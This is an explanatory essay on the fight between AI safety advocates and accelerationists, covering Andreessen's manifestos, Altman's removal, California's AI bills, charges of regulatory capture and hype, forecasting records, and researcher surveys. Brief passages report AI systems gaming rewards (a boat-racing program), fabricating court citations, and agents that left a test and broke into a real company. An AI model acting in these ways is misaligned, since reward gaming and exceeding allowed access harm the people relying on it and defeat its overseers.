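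Andreessen replied within a week. *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) describes his essay of almost 7,000 words attacking the doomers. Andreessen divided them into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that drinking was wicked, and the bootleggers made money by selling alcohol illegally. By this analogy, anyone who warned about AI was either a zealot or a profiteer. The distinction is useful for studying lobbying, but Andreessen hardly considered that someone might have looked at the evidence and been worried by it.

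He also made an argument about the technology itself, claiming that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Shin, 2023). But Bostrom's paperclip argument doesn't depend on the machine being alive, and OpenAI's boat-racing program, which wasn't alive, still pursued the wrong goal.

### A list of enemies

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a shorter but angrier essay (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that "we have enemies", which he said were bad ideas and not bad people. The ideas included "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "sustainability". The list thus grouped the concerns of Yudkowsky and Gebru with content moderation at social media companies. The first two names on his list of "patron saints", which also included Adam Smith, were Jezos and bayeslord.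 404 Media drew attention to his claim that impeding AI was "a form of murder".

The claim sounds absurd, but it rests on the same point about the cost of delay that Wildavsky made. Andreessen thinks AI will prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a slowdown delays this by one year. The slowdown would then cost about 6 million lives, as many as a terrible war. Counting only people alive today, it would be worth that cost if

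r × 8 billion > 6 million

where r is the amount by which the extra year reduces the chance of human extinction. That makes the break-even point 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a hundredth of it, should support the delay. Someone who thinks the risk is practically zero, or that researchers would waste the year, should oppose it and might reasonably be angry about it.

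Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value of their inventions. The public gets the rest, so on this estimate it loses far more from a delay than the company does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks speed serves only investors, but the public would also suffer most of the harm if a release went wrong.

Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power. Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but America built only about a tenth of that number, which Andreessen blames on the precautionary principle. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have, so excessive fear of one technology can leave people with a deadlier one. But cost also stopped many of the plants. The example also fits AI imperfectly, because a reactor accident could not have killed everybody.

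Andreessen writes in the essay that his opponents are suffering from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, and need help to escape from it. This doesn't invite them to argue about probabilities. Someone who says the risk is 10 per cent can defend the figure, but it's hard to know how he could show that he isn't bitter. Fortune (2023) said both of Andreessen's essays were mostly devoted to bashing his ideological opponents. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that Bankman-Fried was on trial that week, and that witnesses were describing what happens when a company ignores risk management. Accelerationists saw FTX as a scandal about effective altruism, but Axios was equally justified in seeing it as a scandal about recklessness.

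### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), the chief operating officer told staff the next day that the decision was due to a breakdown in communications and had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or safety. But Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology "benefits all of humanity". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that some employees took this to mean Altman had been moving too fast.

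The directors said almost nothing more that week, and other people supplied the explanation. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the board's "religion of 'effective altruism'". The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* gives the popular version in its headline and uses the word "coup" in its text. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They were loyal to Altman, and many were also about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion for OpenAI. Altman was back within five days.

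The story of an effective altruist coup had some factual basis. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reports that Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and that Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of its main institutions. Sutskever confirmed in court that the directors met with Anthropic after the dismissal to discuss a possible merger (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). He has also testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission.

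The summary of an outside review, which OpenAI published in March 2024, attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust in him, and not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The company commissioned the review and never released the full report, which could be grounds for doubt, but the directors who dismissed Altman did not give a different reason.

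In May 2026 several of them testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court he was honest and trustworthy. Most of the memo's screenshots came from another executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever has admitted that he didn't check some of her claims with the people concerned, including one about whether a model had to go before an internal safety board. The complaint about safety was that Altman had been untruthful about it.

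Adam D'Angelo's role complicates the coup theory. Semafor counted him among the three directors with deep ties to effective altruism, and he voted to remove Altman, yet he stayed on the board after Altman came back. Reid Hoffman, another early investor, gave an explanation that doesn't depend on ideology, calling the affair "a failure of board governance" (Fortune, 2023).

The coup story still hurt the cause of AI safety. Investors learned that directors with no shares in a company could nearly wipe out its value over a weekend, and they associated this with people who worried about AI. Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to AI safety, told Semafor that the crisis showed the fragility of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

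### Could a founder go to jail?

The quarrel reached the California legislature in February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could sue if they were careless and the model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors, so opponents could call it the doomers' bill.

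Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the best-known school for start-ups, campaigned against the bill. Y Combinator organised a letter in which more than a hundred start-ups warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener called this false. The early text did require developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury, which can mean prison in California. But perjury requires knowingly stating something untrue, so a founder who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed it. Very few founders could afford to train the models the bill covered, which cost more than $100 million.

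The claim was therefore mostly wrong, though it had some basis. A nervous founder might also not want his freedom to depend on a prosecutor's view of what he had known. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, along with a proposed new regulator.

Other objections were stronger. A company that publishes a model's weights can't control what strangers do with them, so academics such as Fei-Fei Li feared that the bill would discourage open models. Talk of jail was still far more effective in the campaign than this argument, because any founder could picture going to jail. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Anthropic said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that it regulated models by their size and not by how people used them.

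### The government takes a side

In July 2024, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, partly because they disliked Joe Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency. After Trump won, people who had mocked doomers online were soon advising him.

JD Vance, the new vice-president and a former venture capitalist, spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The first of these summits, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He said that not every safety concern should be dismissed, but told the audience to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, since the rules might protect the companies more than the public. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the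 American equivalent dropped "safety" from its name in June. Much of their technical work continued.

An essay by Jack Clark prompted David Sacks's attack on Anthropic that October. Clark compared people thinking about AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that people who turn on the light and look at AI see a real creature, and that they will do better if they admit it. He called himself a technological optimist who was also deeply afraid, and he wanted the public to press companies for more openness.

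Sacks answered with his charge of regulatory capture and said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark had not mentioned start-ups, but Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's new law on frontier developers, and had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's AI policy. Sacks's complaint has some force even if Anthropic was entirely sincere, because a company with many lawyers could comply with fifty different state laws more easily than one with none.

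### Subpoenas and election money

A few days before Sacks's post, Nathan Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his house at dinner time that August with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that had campaigned for SB 53. The subpoena demanded Encode's documents about the bill and Calvin's private messages. At least six other non-profits that had criticised OpenAI also received subpoenas. The head of one, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI wanted to know about everyone, including journalists, with whom the group had discussed the company's plan to restructure itself.

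OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company issued the subpoenas to find out whether Musk was funding its opponents. Musk was suing to block the restructuring, Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case, and several other groups had begun opposing OpenAI at about the same time. Whether Musk was funding them is a legitimate question in a lawsuit against a very rich rival, and subpoenas are an ordinary way to ask it. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. Kwon's explanation is less convincing for the demand about SB 53, which had no obvious connection with Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

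A non-profit with a handful of staff has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and its donors and sources may become nervous. OpenAI's subpoenas could therefore deter critics even if the company did not intend them to.

The industry was also raising money for elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million. It could spend unlimited amounts on advertisements as long as it didn't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future wanted a single national policy on AI instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored his state's bill on frontier developers. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, which supports candidates who favour AI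 safeguards.

### Did the word change anyone's mind?

The founders of e/acc didn't think they had converted many people. Bayeslord said that the beliefs "were already there in a lot of people" and that he and his friends had only put a label on them. A 2017 survey by Broockman and his colleagues supports him, since it found that most technology founders already disliked regulation, five years before people began tweeting about "decels". In *Effective obfuscation*, published in her newsletter Citation Needed, Molly White applies the point to both camps, calling effective altruism and e/acc alike a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses.

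Financial incentives support the same conclusion. Andreessen Horowitz owned shares in AI companies, so it would have had reason to fight SB 1047 even if nobody had ever written a manifesto. OpenAI also didn't need effective accelerationism's ideas about thermodynamics to defend itself against Musk.

A shared vocabulary can still change what people do. From 2022, founders who had been privately annoyed by safety advocates could put "e/acc" beside their names, as Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, did, and see how many others had done the same. Critics could also use "doomer" for a researcher who wanted better tests, a senator who wanted a reporting law, and Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut everything down, so that an objection to one served as an objection to all. This gave people who disliked being lumped together a reason to keep quiet.

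Some public positions did change. In May 2023 Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, and two years later he told them that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. By then OpenAI was much bigger, had more rivals and was dealing with a different president. Any of these could explain the change, even if the insult had no effect. To find out whether the mockery persuaded anybody, someone would have had to question the same founders in 2021 and again in 2025.

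Outside the industry, the insult seems to have persuaded very few people. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Sacks and several large technology companies had wanted. When Leading the Future began advertising against Bores, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps immigration officers find people to deport. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, had co-founded Palantir. The committee evidently thought New York's voters would object more to Bores's work there than to his being a "doomer".

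## How much of the distrust of safety advocates is deserved?

Even people who would never call anyone a doomer may distrust safety advocates, and some of their reasons are good. A company that asks for regulation could be trying to weaken its rivals, and a frightening prediction could be an advertisement or a mistake.

### Who would pay for safety rules

The opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) bases the charge of regulatory capture on fixed costs, which a large company can absorb but a start-up can't. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 per cent of its annual revenue on it, based on the rate of about $65 billion a year reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to spend a tenth of it. The columnist adds that Amodei's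 September essay asked for audits but didn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and could cost Anthropic a lot.

Whether a law favours large companies in this way depends on whom it covers. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have spared most start-ups because its threshold was a training cost of more than $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, training also had to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the bill covered adapted versions only if they cost more than $10 million to make. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which opposed the bill, could all have afforded to comply.

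SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is even more lenient towards small companies. The table summarises the law's main duties, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Has trained one, with annual revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk |
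| Has trained one, with annual revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks of using models internally |

According to *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped independent audits, whose cost worries the columnist. The law also starts planning for a public computing cluster, which would help researchers who can't afford their own. Anthropic, labour groups and safety groups supported the law.

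The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that the bill left out small developers, who could also build dangerous models. They gave China's DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. They may be right about the danger, but covering small developers would have subjected those developers to the same burden that other opponents complained about.

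Anthropic did have something to gain. In its letter of support, it said the law would formalise what it and several rivals already did, so compliance would cost Anthropic little, and the law would stop those rivals from quietly doing less. Andrew Ng told KQED that the threat of legal action under SB 1047 would discourage large companies from sharing open-source software with smaller ones. Exemptions would not remove that risk, because a start-up that never trains a large model may still depend on one that Meta gives away.

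The charge of regulatory capture is therefore mostly wrong about the Californian laws. It is stronger against proposals for a federal agency that would test models before release.

### A queue at the DMV

In August 2026 Sacks said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis wanted an agency of this kind, which he called a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for their tests while China won. He thought the proposal was a repackaged "FDA for AI", and said that agencies take years to approve drugs and aircraft.

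The exchange had begun on All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, a claim Anthropic called "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied on X that whether regulation helps big companies depends on what the rules are. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". This is a serious objection, because an agency that approves models might well refuse to let anyone publish weights, since they can't be taken back once published.

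Kahn replies that many regulated industries have plenty of competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all subject to health inspections. He also notes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly controlling nuclear material. He admits that large restaurant chains cope with the rules more easily, but thinks the rules still leave the public better off.

Airlines are a more useful comparison because the American government regulated them in two ways. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Townhall's columnist points out that it approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Congress began dismantling these controls in 1978, and new airlines appeared. The Federal Aviation Administration kept enforcing safety rules, and flying became much safer. So it was the rules on competition, not the safety rules, that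 protected the old airlines. An AI agency would be most open to capture if it could decide how many developers the market needed or let the existing ones agree on a pace among themselves.

Drugs are a better example for Sacks. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects, and so spared many American children. Congress then required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other economists attribute part of the fall to other causes. Small firms today often sell a promising drug to a large company because they can't afford the final trials. Most of the years Sacks complains about go into those trials, since the agency usually reviews the results in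 about a year or less. Even that would be a long time for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months.

The American government has also been controlling releases without an agency. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump, who called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A company with friends in the White House is more likely to influence such requests than a start-up is. A law with published criteria and deadlines would probably be harder to capture.

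### Whether the warnings are advertisements

Sacks made a careful version of the charge of hype in May 2025. He agreed that people could legitimately worry about losing control of AI or losing their jobs to it, but he accused Anthropic of seeking headlines with "the most sensationalist version" of such concerns. Karpf thinks that even sincere warnings give the industry free publicity, since customers may conclude that an AI capable of ending the world can also do their accounting.

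The blogger Scott Alexander replies to both charges, hype and capture. He is not neutral, since he belongs to the Rationalist community and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read story about how AI might take over. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of researchers, most of them academics, and Yoshua Bengio, who has spent his career at a university. Others risked money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign its nondisparagement agreement.

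Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton as an expert with no tie to a large AI company, but that became true only in 2023, when Hinton resigned from Google after a decade there. Another of his examples, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, but by November 2026 Mother Jones was describing him as a member of OpenAI's board. Alexander's point still holds, because Bengio and most of the academics are still valid examples, but the division between insiders and outsiders is less clear than he suggests.

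His second argument is that company founders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither man had a product to sell yet, so neither can have invented the danger to sell one.

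But a founder with a sincere, long-held belief can still choose whichever remedy suits his company. Alexander partly answers this concern in Amodei's case. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. So Amodei can't have come up with his 2026 call for coordination just before selling shares. We still have to look at the thresholds and exemptions in his current proposals to see whether they favour Anthropic.

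Early belief is also weak evidence that the danger is real. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful were more likely than others to start AI companies, so such people would run many of these companies even if they had all overestimated AI.

The warnings seem to work poorly as advertising. Baker complained that Amodei's pessimism was turning the public against AI and making business harder. Zvi adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would be strange if the warnings were meant as publicity. A company might still want its chief executive to speak grandly about danger while its engineers keep quiet about specific faults. Alexander calls stories that the warnings are a corporate plot "clearly false". That is right about the claim that companies made up the danger, but too strong about the claim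 that they sometimes profit from describing it.

### Predictions that people can check

Someone who keeps predicting disasters that don't happen deserves less attention, whatever his motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but distrust precise-looking probabilities of doom and want people to examine each step by which a catastrophe might happen.

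The table lists a selection of dated predictions by people who have warned about AI, so the proportion that came true doesn't show how accurate their predictions are overall.

| Date | Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute | Its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It never built one |
| June 2016 | Amodei and co-authors | AI systems could earn rewards without doing the job their designers wanted | OpenAI's boat-racing program did this within months |
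| November 2016 | Hinton | AI would read scans better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and need radiologists |
| February 2018 | 26 researchers, including Amodei and Jack Clark | AI would make hacking cheaper by automating it | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign |
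| March 2021 | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors | People would read meaning into fluent text from models that understood nothing | In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases ChatGPT made up |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months | This was false for the industry, though Amodei said it came true for many teams at Anthropic |

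The three failures were all predictions of how soon AI would be able to do something, and two of them were boasts rather than warnings. The predictions that came true were about how things would go wrong. So it seems reasonable to take these people more seriously when they describe a danger than when they predict when it will arrive. Sceptics have had failures too, such as Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* describes Pinker, a psychologist, as having doubted further progress since 2019, though this is an opponent's account.

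Some warnings are hard to judge right or wrong. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. No such attack is publicly known, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because people may have gained the ability without using it.

Warnings with a low probability need a different kind of marking. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is

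(p − o)²

where p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A person who gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A person who calls it impossible scores 0 or 1. When nothing happens, the sceptic does very slightly better, which is no reason to call the other person a fool.

It takes many forecasts to tell good judgement from luck. If someone gives 20 unrelated disasters a 10 per cent chance each, about two should happen, but there is a 12 per cent chance that none will, even if every probability is right. With 100 such warnings, the chance of no disasters is less than one in 30,000, so if none happened, we could safely conclude that the person exaggerates.

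Nobody can build up a track record of predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left after a correct prediction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Suppose you think it equally likely that the true chance is 10 per cent or zero. After ten years without extinction, you should still think it 47 per cent likely that the true chance was 10 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.9), down from 50. A decade of safety would hardly count against Hubinger's estimate.

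That is a weakness in such warnings, and the people who make them should have to compensate by predicting smaller things that we can check. Some have begun to. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" seemed likely in 2027. People can judge that prediction if they first agree on what would count. Christiano said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. If no such disaster happens by the end of May 2027, he can say that a reasonable chance isn't a certainty, so he would have done better to give a number.

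People can dispute even incidents that have already happened. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares many alarming AI tests to crashing a car after removing its seatbelts and airbags, because the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. That comparison is a good reason not to assume that every test result predicts what customers will experience, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI's agents, which left their test and broke into a real company.

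### A small circle of donors and friends

Townhall's columnist also alleges that the safety movement and Anthropic depend on the same rich people. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the first three accounts to spread his message belonged to people who run groups with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon had earlier accepted a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, though the column says Moskovitz did. The column also says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, but that figure is hard to check, and much of his money has paid for research.

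Tallinn's donations fit poorly with the columnist's conclusion that Anthropic's owners fund the movement to regulate it so as to shut out competitors. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter asked for a pause that would have included Anthropic. An investor who wanted Anthropic to win would be unlikely to fund a campaign for that. But a few donors do have a lot of influence over which kinds of safety work exist, and someone who hopes for a grant from Tallinn or Moskovitz has a reason not to criticise the companies they invested in.

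Some evidence suggests that the movement was too gentle with AI companies. *What just happened?*, an essay from within the community, describes a long unwillingness to challenge powerful institutions and says that criticism of AI companies was rare until recently. This is nearly the opposite of the image of doomers trying to destroy the industry, and it may be the most damaging charge against safety advocates.

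Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from a group of friends. If twenty people read the same blogs, live together and work for one another's organisations, their twenty estimates of p(doom) may contain little more information than two or three independent ones. Hinton and Bengio made their names in AI research long before the Rationalists existed, so by this standard they are much better witnesses than Coxon or Kokotajlo. The same discount should apply when several investors who appear on the same podcast agree that regulation would be ruinous.

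METR, the non-profit that Amodei has suggested as an outside evaluator, has a more specific problem, which is its ties to AI companies. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to return. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano, the OpenAI director.

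METR told Mother Jones that it accepts no money from AI companies and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations. METR itself disclosed the job offer, and says anyone in that position would now have to withdraw from the project. These rules are sensible, but they can't make up for the lack of a legal right of access. Anthropic compares such evaluators to bank examiners, whom a bank can't send away if it dislikes their findings. Sacks is therefore partly right that METR isn't independent. The obvious remedy is a law that gives evaluators access, but he opposes that kind of law.

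### Harms that have already happened

In Prospect's account of the panic after Coxon's resignation, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says reporters too readily believe people in the industry who predict paradise or doom, while putting critics in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe of University College London argues that if we write regulations for "a future fantasy", we neglect the technology we already have and the companies that control it. Their examples of present harm include data centres' energy use, the theft of writers' and artists' work, and low pay for the people who prepare training data.

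In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also argued that nobody can properly test a general-purpose AI system for safety. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, and nobody can write such a description for a machine that is meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres wanted companies to build systems for defined tasks instead. Many safety advocates would agree that general systems are hard to test, so the two groups disagree less on this point than their reputations suggest.

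The wording of SB 53 gives the neglect charge some support. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributes to one teenager's suicide, or a hiring program that rejects thousands of qualified women, falls outside that definition. But Newsom signed the law on companion chatbots two weeks later, so California's legislators dealt with both kinds of harm in the same session.

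Researchers have also tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about extinction became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and people in general remained more concerned about those immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it doesn't show how donors divide their money or how senators divide their time. Money and time are limited in a way that worry isn't, so a foundation that gives $10 million to study rogue AI can't also give that money to the people who label training data.

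### What a speaker's motive can tell us

Most of these charges are partly about motive, which affects how much we can learn from someone's warning. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer would benefit from a frightening headline and would call it dangerous 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was. His warning should leave your estimate at 10 per cent. Now suppose an outsider with nothing to gain would warn that it was dangerous 60 per cent of the time if it was and 20 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Her warning should raise your estimate to 25 per cent.

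A developer's profit motive means his warning can't count as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would be wrong to lower it to zero because Amodei stands to profit, or to raise it to 50 per cent because he sounds sincere.

Investors who oppose regulation deserve the same treatment. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in AI companies, and other sceptics also have money at stake. Ng manages a fund that builds start-ups, and Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still had stakes, directly or through his firm, in more than 400 companies with ties to AI while he was shaping the government's policy on it. Sacks denied using his position for profit. He could still be right about queues despite these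 stakes, just as Amodei could be right about danger despite Anthropic's plan to sell shares.

In September 2026, Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* reproduced a post in which Sacks told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they wished and to "stop pretending" that their reasons were purely altruistic. He said they feared lawsuits and wanted to give customers more reliable products. He may well be right, but a dangerous model is delayed whether the company acts out of altruism or fear of being sued.

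## Do AI researchers privately share the scorn for caution?

Most AI researchers are not company heads or presidential advisers, and several surveys have asked for their views anonymously. Few of them look down on safety work, but they are split over whether AI development should slow down. The surveys reveal much less about whether researchers hide their worries from one another.

### Private doubts and mistaken guesses

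In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. One of his main examples is people who praised communist governments they privately disliked. An engineer who thinks a launch is reckless but joins in a joke about doomers does the same on a small scale.

If enough of his colleagues also lie in public about their views, each may think that the others are sincere. This mistake is called pluralistic ignorance, and the landlords in the 1972 study made it about one another. It can also occur without anybody lying, since colleagues who never discuss a subject can misjudge one another. Lying doesn't always produce it, because everyone may already know what the others really think.

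Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott measured pluralistic ignorance in Saudi Arabia in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). They asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87 per cent said yes. But when the men guessed how many of the others in the room would agree, they guessed about 63 per cent on average. The economists then told half of the men the true figure. About 32 per cent of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Some months later, the wives of the men who had been told the figure were also more likely to have applied for a job.

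A gap of 24 points between opinions and guesses doesn't by itself prove that the men had really misjudged one another. Someone who has no idea what others think may guess about 50 per cent, so people will tend to underestimate any large majority. The men's change of behaviour is better evidence.

### A survey that asked researchers to guess

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The table gives five of the statements in shortened form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but respondents were left to define it for themselves.

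| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | Roughly an even split |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily use for harm | 59% | 57% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | About 41% |
| NLP research will be good for the world | 87% | Below 72% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

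The first three statements are the closest to caution about AI, and respondents estimated their colleagues' views well on all of them. On releasing easily misused systems, the gap between estimated and actual views was 2 points. At least in this field, there was no sign that most researchers favored caution but believed they were in the minority.

The survey also asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some 36 per cent agreed, and others commented that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Respondents also guessed their colleagues' answers, but Michael and colleagues don't mention this question when they discuss researchers' mistaken beliefs about one another's views.

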